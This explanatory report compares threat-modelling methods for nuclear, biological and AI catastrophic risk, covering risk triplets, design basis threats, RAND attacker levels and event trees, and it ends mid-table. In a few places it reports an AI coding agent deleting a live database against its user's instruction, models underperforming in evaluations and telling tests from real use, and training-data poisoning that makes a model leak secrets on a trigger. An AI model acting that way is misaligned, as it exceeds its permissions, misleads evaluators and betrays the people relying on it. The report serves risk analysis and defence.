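# Threat modelling methods shared by nuclear, biological and AI catastrophic risk, and how well they have been tested

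## What is a threat model, and what do the three risks share?

Threat modelling is a family of methods for working out who or what could cause serious harm, by which steps, and past which defences. Government analysts and engineers have long used such methods on nuclear and biological dangers, and AI researchers have adopted them more recently. In all three fields, the worst events have happened rarely or never, so analysts cannot estimate their frequency from past records as an insurer can for house fires.

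Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, in August 1945. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) judges that even those bombings offer only limited information about a conflict with modern weapons. The National Academies' earlier *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* (2008) notes a similar difficulty in biology, where analysts can plot the likely losses from natural disasters and chemical accidents much more easily than those from bioterrorism. For AI, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) distinguishes harms that already occur, such as fraud and false information, from catastrophic ones, whose triggering conditions it considers insufficiently understood. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments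 may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

A long period without a catastrophe is only limited evidence of how likely one is. Suppose an event has the same chance of occurring every year, and eighty years pass without it. If the yearly chance were one in ten, a run that long would have a probability of only about 2 in 10,000, so we can all but rule that figure out. At one in a hundred, the probability would be about 45 per cent, and at one in a thousand, about 92 per cent. The run is therefore only about twice as likely at one in a thousand as at one in a hundred, although the yearly chances differ tenfold. For AI even this weak inference is doubtful, because the systems change so fast that there is no reason to expect the yearly chance to stay the same.

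Analysts respond by breaking the event into parts. They have little evidence on how often terrorists would succeed with a nuclear device, but an engineer can test how often a given radiation detector at a road border crossing picks up a given source. The nuclear committee thought risk analysis could help with many smaller questions like this.

### Hazards, scenarios and two kinds of model

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactor, a pathogen or a capability of an AI system. It exists whether or not anything goes wrong. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of crossing an ocean, where the hazard is the same for everyone but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. In their account, safeguards reduce the risk but never to zero.

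A scenario is a stated sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of a complete scenario: the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already be in place, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. The paper criticises most public attempts to estimate AI risk for covering only the hazard. Developers measure what a model can do and report a score, which describes the hazard but not who would use the capability, against what target, or past which defences.

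A risk model is a set of scenarios with an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is. A threat model is the part that deals with deliberate harm. For a research reactor, the risk model would cover pump failure, flooding and sabotage, while the threat model would cover only sabotage. But usage varies. Touzet and colleagues point out that the US standards agency NIST has included non-adversarial sources of harm under "threat modelling", and writers on AI often do the same.

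### The triplet

Kaplan and Garrick, two American risk consultants, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario then takes one line in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is one line from each field. The figures are invented and carry no information about the real risks.

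| Field | What can happen? | How likely, per year? | How bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | In a crisis, a warning system reports an attack that is not under way; leaders believe the report and retaliate | 1 in 5,000 | 10 million deaths |
| Biological | A group obtains a pathogen and releases it in a city; doctors recognise the outbreak late | 1 in 500 | 2,000 deaths |
| AI | A developer releases a model with weak safeguards; criminals adapt it to attack a power grid; the grid's defences miss the attack | 1 in 100 | 50 deaths and a week without power |

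The column that is hardest to fill in differs from field to field. Physicists can estimate the immediate deaths from a nuclear explosion fairly well, though the National Academies committee on nuclear risk listed fires, damage in modern cities and climatic effects as much less certain. The probability is even less certain. For a pathogen, filling in the third column requires two further models, one of how the agent reaches people through air, food or water, and one of how likely each dose is to make them ill. For AI, all three columns are uncertain, including the first, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

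The nuclear committee added a fourth question, about the period in which the events might happen. The period matters because a chance of 1 in 100 a year, if it held steady, would amount to about 63 per cent over a century.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the common shorthand for this, "risk is probability times consequence", was misleading. For example, one scenario might kill 10 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 10, and another might kill 10,000 with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Both average one death a year, yet a government would prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by severity, add up the probabilities from the worst end, and draw a curve showing the chance of damage at or above each level. If these are the only two scenarios and they cannot both occur in the same year, the chance of at least 10 deaths is 0.1001 and the chance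 of at least 10,000 is 0.0001. An analyst who is unsure of the probabilities draws a family of such curves, each with a stated degree of confidence.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability, if probability means a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick used the word this way and kept "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials. They defined the scale with a lottery, in which a probability of 0.632 is the confidence someone would have of drawing a number no higher than 632 from coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, probability is needed precisely when data are scarce. But a probability can be meaningful in this sense and still be inaccurate, and nobody is in a position to check a panel of experts' degree of belief about nuclear war.

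Critics of early reactor studies had also objected that the list of scenarios has no end and that the dangerous one may be one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an "other" line to the table to cover every scenario not on the list. They argued that its probability can also be based on evidence, since no such scenario has occurred in all the years of experience so far. This reply is reasonable for turbines that have run at many plants over many years. But there are few years of experience with a new pathogen or a new AI model, and the eighty-year example shows how little even a long period without an event proves about very rare events.

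### Accident, attack and interaction

A scenario can start with an accident, in which a system or person fails without anyone intending it, or with a deliberate attack. Disaster can also emerge from interactions, even when every part works as intended and every participant acts defensively.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this last kind "structural" risk. They illustrated it with the European railways of 1914. On a prominent but disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables, working as designed, forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. In their AI example, better data processing might let one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, and the fear of losing these weapons could push even a defensive government to escalate first.

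These kinds overlap. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The crash was an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced it to career and market pressure.

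Each field has concentrated on different kinds of threat. Nuclear analysis has two traditions. Since the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, reactor engineers have worked mostly on accidents, using probabilistic risk assessment (estimating risk by breaking scenarios into events and combining their probabilities). Researchers on nuclear war have studied deliberate choice and interaction. The 2023 committee listed seven classes of path to war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. Only two of those names suggest a breakdown of equipment or command. On the biological side, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment compared the risks of terrorist attack with each of 28 pathogens. Laboratory accidents and natural epidemics are mostly studied by other specialists.

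Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that AI researchers had covered misuse and accidents well but structural risks poorly. That has partly changed. Bengio and colleagues now list "systemic risks" as a category alongside malicious use and malfunctions, but the category covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, which are quite different from a crisis between armed states. The public scenarios that Touzet and colleagues reviewed tend to cover one domain at a time, such as cyberattack or the creation of biological threats.

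### What the three risks have in common, and where they part

Data is sparse for all three risks, and in each, several barriers usually stand between the hazard and the catastrophe. An attacker must acquire something dangerous, make it work, avoid detection and reach a target, and defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each step. Step-by-step methods are attractive because a single barrier may have been tested even when the whole sequence has not.

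The third shared feature is that a few actors can decide the outcome. A handful of leaders control the use of nuclear weapons, and one small group could release a pathogen. A small number of AI models, mostly from American and Chinese developers, underlie products in medicine, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in many places at once. Statistics about large populations are a poor guide to how so few actors will behave, and these actors may also watch the defences and change their plans. The risks differ in how easily the relevant people can be identified. Governments know who commands the missiles, but they may have no idea who is planning a biological attack. The few AI developers have hundreds of millions of weekly users, any of whom might misuse a model.

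The three risks differ first in their physical bottlenecks. Building a nuclear weapon requires special material that inspectors can count and guards can lock up. Producing a pathogen requires a sample and laboratory skill, which are easier to obtain and much harder to monitor. Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits who can make one. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can copy and modify it outside the developer's control.

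The three risks also differ in how harm spreads. A contagious pathogen multiplies after release, so a small event can grow into a large one without the attacker doing anything more. A nuclear explosion does not reproduce itself, although people can multiply the damage by retaliating. AI falls between the two. Its faults can spread through shared models and connected software, and the World Internet Conference experts count self-replication among the catastrophic possibilities.

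Threat models go out of date much faster for AI than for nuclear risk, although new weapons and adversaries do change nuclear risk too. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, whereas a year earlier the limit was tasks of under ten minutes. They also observed that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years.

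The sharpest difference is that an AI system, unlike a reactor or a pathogen, can plan and act. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after its user had asked it to pause changes. No attacker was involved, and "component failure" describes the event poorly, since the agent carried out a series of operations with real permissions. AI systems are also harder to test than physical equipment such as pressure vessels, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and in experiments some have underperformed when researchers evaluated them.

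### What can move between fields, and how to judge it

People who say that AI should "learn from nuclear safety" may have any of four things in mind: vocabulary, structure, numbers or institutions.

Vocabulary moves between fields most easily. For example, the 2023 nuclear committee and Touzet and colleagues both build on the triplet. But people can use the same terms to mean different things. The 2008 bioterrorism panel heard officials use technical terms in ambiguous, conflicting and sometimes incorrect ways during briefings, and it urged the Department of Homeland Security to adopt an explicit lexicon.

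Structure means the form of the analysis, such as a diagram that branches at each success or failure. Analysts can use the same structure in a new field if the hazard there unfolds in steps they can list.

Numerical estimates are the hardest part of a threat model to transfer from one risk to another. Kaplan and Garrick showed how to estimate the rate of turbine shutdowns at one power plant from records of similar turbines elsewhere, which works because the machines are alike. Analysts of nuclear war draw on human behaviour in other catastrophes, with large uncertainties. A valve's failure rate can't be used to estimate the failure rate of an AI model's safeguards.

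Institutions here means the rules about who must carry out an analysis, who audits it and what level of risk is tolerable. Mature industries often settle these questions in law, but Touzet and colleagues list most of them as open for AI. Copying the rules without the numbers would also leave a regulator with a risk threshold but no trustworthy estimate to compare with it.

Whether a method is worth applying to another risk depends on how well it works, and four tests each assess a different aspect of this. One is coverage, which is whether the scenarios include those that matter. The nuclear committee said that its own scenario classes were not exhaustive, and warned that leaving classes out understates the risk.

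A method is repeatable if two competent teams with the same evidence reach the same result. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational observers with the same evidence must agree, but this claim is about ideal reasoners. Only an experiment can show whether real teams come close to agreeing.

A threat model is accurate if it agrees with what later happens, or with other evidence that the analysts did not use to build it. A perfectly repeatable method can still be wrong every time if all the teams share a mistaken assumption.

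A result is useful for decisions if it helps someone choose better, which does not always require an accurate estimate of the total risk. The National Academies committee found it unclear whether an overall figure for nuclear risk was relevant to policy, but saw value in comparing options, such as which facilities to inspect and how often. An analyst can get two risks wrong by a factor of ten and still rank them correctly, provided the estimates are both too high or both too low.

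## How do analysts describe who might cause a catastrophe?

When a scenario involves deliberate harm, analysts usually ask whether the person or group behind it wants to cause the harm (intent), is able to (capability) and will get the chance (opportunity). Someone may have one of these without the others, as when a technician at a research reactor has the opportunity every working day but never forms the intent, or a militant group wants to attack for decades but never recruits anyone with the skill.

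The headings vary between organisations. In a second report on nuclear risk (2024), the National Academies grouped US agencies' methods for studying adversaries under three questions: what adversaries know, what they want and what they have. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance to governments on protecting nuclear material, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), separates motivation, such as money or a grudge, from intent, such as theft or sabotage. It treats access to a site as part of capability.

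Scoring intent, capability and opportunity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores can rank groups in the wrong order, because a score of 4 means more than a score of 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Suppose Group A scores 2 for intent, 5 for capability and 5 for opportunity, and Group B scores 4, 4 and 3. The products are 50 and 48, so Group A looks slightly more dangerous. Now suppose the scores from 1 to 5 stand for chances of 0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Group A's combined chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8 per cent, and Group B's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5 per cent, which makes Group B about three times as dangerous.

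Using real probabilities from the start does not remove the other difficulty, which is that intent, capability and opportunity affect one another. Imagine 100 groups, of which ten want to attack, ten have the ability and ten have access to a target. Multiplying the fractions gives 1 in 1,000, so an analyst would not expect any of the 100 groups to have all three. But a group that wants to attack will look for skilled recruits and a way in. If five of the ten willing groups acquire the ability, and four of those five find access, then four of the 100 are ready to attack, forty times the estimate from multiplication. The correct formula makes each probability depend on what comes before it:

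P(intent, capability and opportunity) = P(intent) × P(capability, given intent) × P(opportunity, given both)

With these invented numbers, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. The National Academies recommends conditional probabilities of this kind. It also notes that they can depend on the defender's actions, since reducing a country's vulnerabilities may change what its adversaries do.

### The design basis threat

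A design basis threat is an official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defend against. Security staff plan for that adversary much as a structural engineer designs for an earthquake of a stated strength. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat*, a short information sheet for governments, the method helps make protection effective without making it more elaborate than necessary. The agency's guidance is not binding, but many states have adopted it in their national regulations.

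The IAEA advises officials to begin by collecting information from many sources, including intelligence agencies, police, customs, Interpol and incident reports from the operators of nuclear sites. They should also look at attacks on other critical infrastructure for possible parallels, and consider capabilities that an adversary could credibly have but has never shown. Its guide lists twenty attributes for each adversary, from numbers, weapons and funding to computer skills, local sympathisers and willingness to die. Officials also judge each source's trustworthiness and technical expertise, because an honest informant may still misunderstand what a piece of equipment can do. At this stage they describe the adversaries and leave specific plans of attack for later.

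Next, officials choose which adversaries and attributes go into the design basis threat. They identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, and drop any adversary who could not cause those consequences. In judging this, they must ignore the guards and fences already in place. If they dropped an adversary because a fence would stop it, the operator might take the fence down, since no adversary left on the list would make it necessary.

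Officials may also drop an adversary who is capable but seems unwilling. The IAEA urges caution and tells them to consider how good their evidence about motive is. They should record the reason for every exclusion so that they can reverse it if new information arrives. The IAEA also suggests that a state consider a design basis threat for less dangerous material if it knows of a highly capable adversary whose intention is unknown. An analyst who multiplied scores and gave unknown intent a low score would instead rank that adversary lower.

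Officials then sort the remaining adversaries into types and give each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. Suppose the assessment describes one group with twelve members and no technical skill, and another with three members and an expert insider. Combining the highest value for each attribute would produce a group of twelve attackers with an expert insider, which nobody has reason to expect.

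Officials next adjust the assumed capability for policy reasons. They tend to raise it when they want to allow for poor data or for threats that grow over time, and to lower it to limit costs. They may compare the expense with that of protecting other dangerous things, such as chemicals or biological agents. The number of attackers in the final document therefore depends on spending decisions as well as on judgements about the threat. Officials then adapt the description to the particular site or transport route, take comments, and settle the text.

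The IAEA's model version is a form with columns for armed and unarmed adversaries and blanks for details such as their numbers, funding, insider help, tactics and tools. States keep the completed forms secret for good reason, but this means outside researchers can't check how well the forms describe real attackers.

Some adversaries will be too strong for any operator to stop. The IAEA asks each state to set a threshold of adversary capability above which the state takes the main responsibility, using its own forces and contingency plans, with the operator in a supporting role. A design basis threat therefore also divides responsibility between a company and its government. A company can meet its legal duty in full and still be unable to stop an attack above the threshold, so the public's safety in that case depends on the state's arrangements.

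The last step is review. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of a suitable interval between reviews, with earlier reviews after a significant attack anywhere in the world, a change in the law or a change at the facility. If adversaries suddenly show a new capability, a full review may take too long, so the agency suggests preparing sets of extra measures in advance, one for each raised level of threat. Reviewing every 12 to 18 months may be enough for threats from armed intruders, but AI models can change a great deal in that time.

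### Types of attacker and models of what they want

A typology sorts possible attackers into kinds, so that analysts can reason about each kind without knowing who the individuals are. A simple typology for biological attacks might separate state programmes, organised groups and lone specialists. A state has staff and money but must fear retaliation. A group has members who might inform on it. A lone specialist with laboratory access needs no recruits and may give little warning. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

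The IAEA lets officials use names such as "terrorists" and "criminals" for convenience, but wants them to define each type by its attributes. This is good advice for biology too, where a "terrorist group" might be anything from three amateurs to an organisation with its own laboratory. When a typology is based on only a few past cases, the next attacker may not fit any of its types.

Multi-attribute models go further into what one particular actor wants. As the National Academies describes them, the analyst lists the objectives of a nuclear state or terrorist group, weights each by how much it seems to matter to that actor, and works out which behaviour would pose the greatest risk. The global risk and decision analysis team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, has used such models. In the simplest form, the value of an option *a* to the actor is a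 weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + …

Here each *w* is the weight on one objective, and each *v* is how well the option serves that objective. Suppose a government is deciding whether to seek nuclear weapons and cares only about military security and its economy. Experts rate seeking the weapons at 8 out of 10 for security and 2 for the economy, and abstaining at 4 and 8. If security has a weight of 0.65 and the economy 0.35, seeking the weapons scores 5.9 and abstaining 5.4. If the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the scores are 5.3 and 5.8, and the prediction changes from seeking to abstaining. The options score equally when the weight on security is 0.6.

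The weights come from political scientists and intelligence experts, and it is doubtful that anyone can estimate a foreign leader's weights precisely enough to tell 0.55 from 0.65. Experts can still use the model to see that their disagreement is over a single number. Analysts can also extend it to an actor's choice between targets, which depends on the targets' defences as well as on what the actor wants.

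### Levels of attacker

Companies that train advanced AI models have to protect the weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity" by the resources behind a single attack, rather than describing particular enemies.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
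|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100, with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by a leading state |

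RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways of attacking and scored how feasible each was for each level of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND used these scores to help decide which defences a company needs. A defence generally becomes necessary at the lowest attacker level at which the attack it blocks scores above 1. Security Level 3, for example, is the protection needed against attackers at level 3.

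A single scale is easy to use, but RAND acknowledged that it simplifies. Insiders fit it worst, because a senior researcher may have little money but already has access to the weights. RAND put insiders in level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal gang, though the two sets of measures only partly overlap. The experts agreed much less about levels 4 and 5 than about levels 1 to 3, so the scores are least certain for the most capable attackers, who are also the best at hiding their successes.

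The scale describes a single operation, not how many operations there will be. If each operation had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeded would be about 64 per cent. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, although these would not all be against the same company.

RAND made only small changes to the report in June 2024, but others have since built on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the five levels and applies them to the techniques used to build AI models, which are harder to guard because people can pass them on in conversation. Experts consulted for the paper considered some attacks feasible even at level 1, including using exposed passwords and working through former employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,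 Tzfati et al., 2026) bases a security standard for AI data centres on the top level.

AI may change what attackers at each level can do. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will give more and more power to attackers with few resources. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to measure how much AI access helps lower-skilled attackers. A hobbyist with $1,000 remains at level 1 however good the AI tools become, but more attacks may become feasible at that level. A company that relies on the 2024 scores would then underestimate its weakest opponents.

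RAND's levels also differ from a design basis threat because the organisation using them decides which adversary to prepare for, whereas in nuclear security the state decides this for the operator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out only what protection each level would require. They say that defending against the top two levels might require government help, but they do not set a point at which a government must take over.

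### When the AI system may be the actor

All these schemes assume that the actor is a person, a group or a state. An AI system could also cause harm through its own actions, without anyone wanting it to. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, therefore avoids the term "threat modelling", which implies that somebody poses the threat. Three of the seven dimensions in his scheme deal with the actor.

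Intent is whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. Competency is whether it occurs because a model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Entity is whether humans, an AI system or a combination cause the harm. Chin classes the use of AI to make biological weapons as intentional, competent and human, since a malicious person exploits a capable model. If a hospital's AI system misread scans and nobody noticed, the harm would be unintentional and incompetent. The entity would be the AI or a combination, depending on how much the doctors relied on the system.

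The classification helps analysts choose a remedy. Chin matches intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities and securing the model, and unintentional harm with clearer accountability and investigation of failures. When the AI itself is the source of harm, he suggests making AI agents' actions more visible.

Some cases are hard to classify. When the coding agent mentioned earlier deleted a live database, it failed to follow an instruction, which suggests incompetence, but it succeeded in deleting the database. A harder case would be an AI system that pursued a goal nobody had given it. This would be an accident for the developer, but the system could act as purposefully as a burglar, which a choice between misuse and accident does not capture.

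The older breakdown into intent, capability and opportunity can still help analysts describe AI systems, but the evidence is different. Developers can test an AI system's capability directly, which no government can do with a terrorist group. They also control much of its opportunity, because they decide which files, accounts and tools it can reach. Whatever corresponds to intent is the hardest to establish, because an AI system has no associates who might inform on it and its behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use.

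In nuclear security, the closest equivalent is the insider, whom the IAEA defines as someone with authorised access who could commit or assist a harmful act. An insider may join intending to do harm or turn against the organisation later. Security staff at AI companies already worry about a similar threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that attackers might tamper with training data so that a model leaks secrets when it receives a certain trigger. A human would then be using the model's access to do harm, which an analyst who looked only for human insiders might miss. The comparison is limited because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy would have the same flaw.

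### Comparing the schemes, and the argument over intent

| Scheme | What it records | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | Motives, numbers, skills and equipment of the adversary a site must defeat | Intelligence, police and incident reports, and a policy decision on cost | How likely an attack is; adversaries above the threshold |
| Actor typology | Kinds of attacker and their usual traits | Past cases and expert knowledge | Kinds of attacker not yet seen |
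| Multi-attribute model | An actor's objectives and their weights | Judgements of political and intelligence experts | Actors nobody has identified |
| RAND's attacker levels | People, time, money and access behind one operation | Expert judgement and records of past attacks | Intent; number of attempts |
| Chin's dimensions | Whether harm is intended, comes from success or failure, and has a human or AI source | A worked-out scenario and tests of the model | How capable the actor is; how likely the harm is |

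The schemes differ most over intent, which analysts of bioterrorism have argued about since at least the late 1990s. In *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, complained that assessments had focused on vulnerabilities, worst cases and what technology made possible, and had paid little attention to what was known about actual adversaries. For example, the list of dangerous agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up in 1999 ranked pathogens without considering who might use them. The Center acknowledged that newer assessments by the Department of Homeland Security were far better computationally, but thought they had kept the same emphasis and so could not show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or natural disease.

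Defenders of focusing on capability reply that intent is hard to observe and can change quickly. A trusted employee can turn hostile within a year, whereas learning to produce a pathogen takes much longer. The Center itself accepted that this focus was to some extent necessary because intelligence was scarce. The IAEA warns that protection designed only for known threats may fail against future ones. Analysts can ask experts to estimate the probability of intent, but the experts often have no more evidence than anyone else.

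The National Academies found that studies of nuclear war often focus on how an adversary state makes decisions, while studies of nuclear terrorism mostly focus on whether dangerous material is available. The difference makes sense because analysts can study the leaders of a known nuclear state for years.

In biological defence, whether to plan around attackers' capabilities or their intentions depends largely on how long the defence takes to build. A new vaccine may take years, and nobody can forecast a small group's intentions that far ahead, so planners have good reason to prepare for what attackers could do. Investigators deciding whom to watch next month should rely much more on evidence of intent. The Center's complaint is strongest when a government has to divide money between bioterrorism and natural epidemics, because a ranking of pathogens by the damage they could do does not measure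 how likely anyone is to use them.

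## How do analysts trace the steps that lead to a catastrophe?

After describing who might cause a catastrophe, many analysts use an event tree to work out how it could happen. An event tree is a diagram that starts from a first event and branches at each later success or failure. Each route through the tree is one scenario, and analysts multiply the probabilities of the branches along it to get the probability of that scenario.

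Event trees grew out of decision trees, which mathematicians had developed mainly to help businesses choose between actions with uncertain results. Reactor analysts changed the name because a reactor's safety systems respond largely automatically, so few of the branches are decisions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975). When analysts later applied event trees to terrorism, they again included branches for people's decisions.

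### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers tried for twenty years to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for US weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events", studying each event separately and then combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, as Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016). Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

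A second attempt in the mid-1960s produced implausibly low estimates. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, hired a Californian firm, which put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common causes, which make several safeguards fail together. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. Multiplying the pumps' separate failure rates would make this joint failure seem far less likely than it is.

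In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a much larger study. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, using more powerful computers, a growing body of operating records and fault trees (diagrams that work back from a failure to its causes). The project took three years and cost $3 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation during the study and published the final report in October 1975.

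One of the team's examples begins with a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. Five safety functions should then limit the harm, in roughly this order: stopping the nuclear chain reaction, cooling the core, removing radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building sealed. Each can succeed or fail, so the tree has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 routes. If all five succeed, the consequences are small.

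Many routes in such a tree are physically impossible or make no difference to the outcome. To show how to remove them, the team left out the first function and divided core cooling into an early phase, which injects water, and a later phase, which recirculates it. This tree also has 32 routes. But if early cooling fails, the core melts and the building eventually fails too, whatever later cooling does. If heat removal fails, steam pressure breaks the building open and the pumps for later cooling stop working. Only 12 routes remain:

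| Early cooling | Heat removal | Later cooling | Building | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Holds or fails | 4 |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | 2 |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2 |
| Fails | Works or fails | No longer matters | Fails | 4 |

Each count includes routes where the removal of radioactive material succeeds and routes where it fails, which affects how much could escape. The team then added a branch for electric power. The cooling and removal systems all need electricity, so a power failure disables them together and adds only one route, bringing the total to 13.

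The team pointed out that drawing events as separate branches does not make them independent. In a reactor, engineers can often use physics to work out which failures will cause others. The team had few records of whole safety functions failing, so it calculated the probabilities of those failures mainly from fault trees of the equipment involved.

The study changed engineers' priorities by showing that small leaks of cooling water mattered more than people had thought and the largest pipe breaks mattered less. But officials presented the numbers with too much confidence. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that the odds at poker are far more certain than the study's estimates.

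In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis endorsed the study's methods and praised how the team had traced accident sequences. It also found that the team had underestimated the uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the study's peer review inadequate. Two months later, equipment failures and human error caused a small loss of coolant that partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

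### From accidents to attacks

An attack chain is the route through an event tree where the attacker succeeds at every stage. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, unless the attacker can try again or find another way. An analyst can therefore write the chain as a list of stages, without drawing the branches where the attack fails.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, divides nuclear terrorism into four stages: acquiring nuclear material, processing it, building a device and using it. It told the National Academies committee that analysts can break the probability of a scenario into the probabilities of these stages. The agency does this because analysts may know much more about one stage than another, and can direct research to where it would help most.

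Suppose experts put the chance of acquisition anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but agree on each of the last three stages to within a factor of two. The estimate for the whole chain then spans a factor of 100 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 800. Learning the exact chance of acquisition would reduce that range to eightfold, while learning the exact chances of the other three stages would still leave a hundredfold range. However, the National Academies notes that uncertainty can increase if analysts discover a way for things to go wrong that they had missed.

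The starting point also affects the estimated probability. An event tree for nuclear terrorism might begin when a group decides to seek a weapon, or when it already has the material for one. The second tree will give a much higher probability of attack, because the group has already passed what may be the hardest stage. Two estimates are directly comparable only if they start from the same event.

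Full event trees can become very large, especially if analysts want more than two outcomes at a branch. Ten stages with two outcomes each give 1,024 routes, and ten with three outcomes each give 59,049. Analysts can arrange the branches to suit the information they have, rather than in chronological order, as long as each probability takes account of everything earlier in the tree.

Biological scenarios can take the same form, and the Department of Homeland Security built its 2006 bioterrorism assessment around an event tree. For AI misuse, Chin sketches a chain in which a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a harmful agent. He treats AI mainly as helping with steps attackers would have to take anyway. The developer could act early in the chain by limiting what the tool can do, and health authorities could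 act late by containing an outbreak.

Chin's chain for cyberattacks is similar, but the harm at the end depends heavily on the target. Attacks on a hospital's booking system and a power grid may share most of their early stages. In theory, AI agents could also carry out the whole chain without human involvement, so an analyst cannot assume that the number of skilled people limits the number of attempts.

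A chain of stages works less well for some other AI risks. In one of Chin's scenarios, companies gradually replace workers with AI until people can no longer support themselves and lose control over their lives. The scenario has no attacker and no single stage at which someone succeeds. Chin calls such a pathway non-linear because many changes interact. An analyst can still draw it as a flowchart, but multiplying the probabilities of its boxes would give a figure with little meaning.

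### Calculating the expected harm

For an attack with definite stages, the expected harm per year is:

Expected harm = A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × H

Here *A* is the number of attempts per year, *H* is the average harm from each success, and each *p* is the probability of getting through one stage, given success at all earlier stages. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI with the same three parts. Other researchers have applied that method to cyberattacks.

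The following case uses invented numbers for an unspecified attack.

| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far | Chance of getting through this stage |
|---|---|---|
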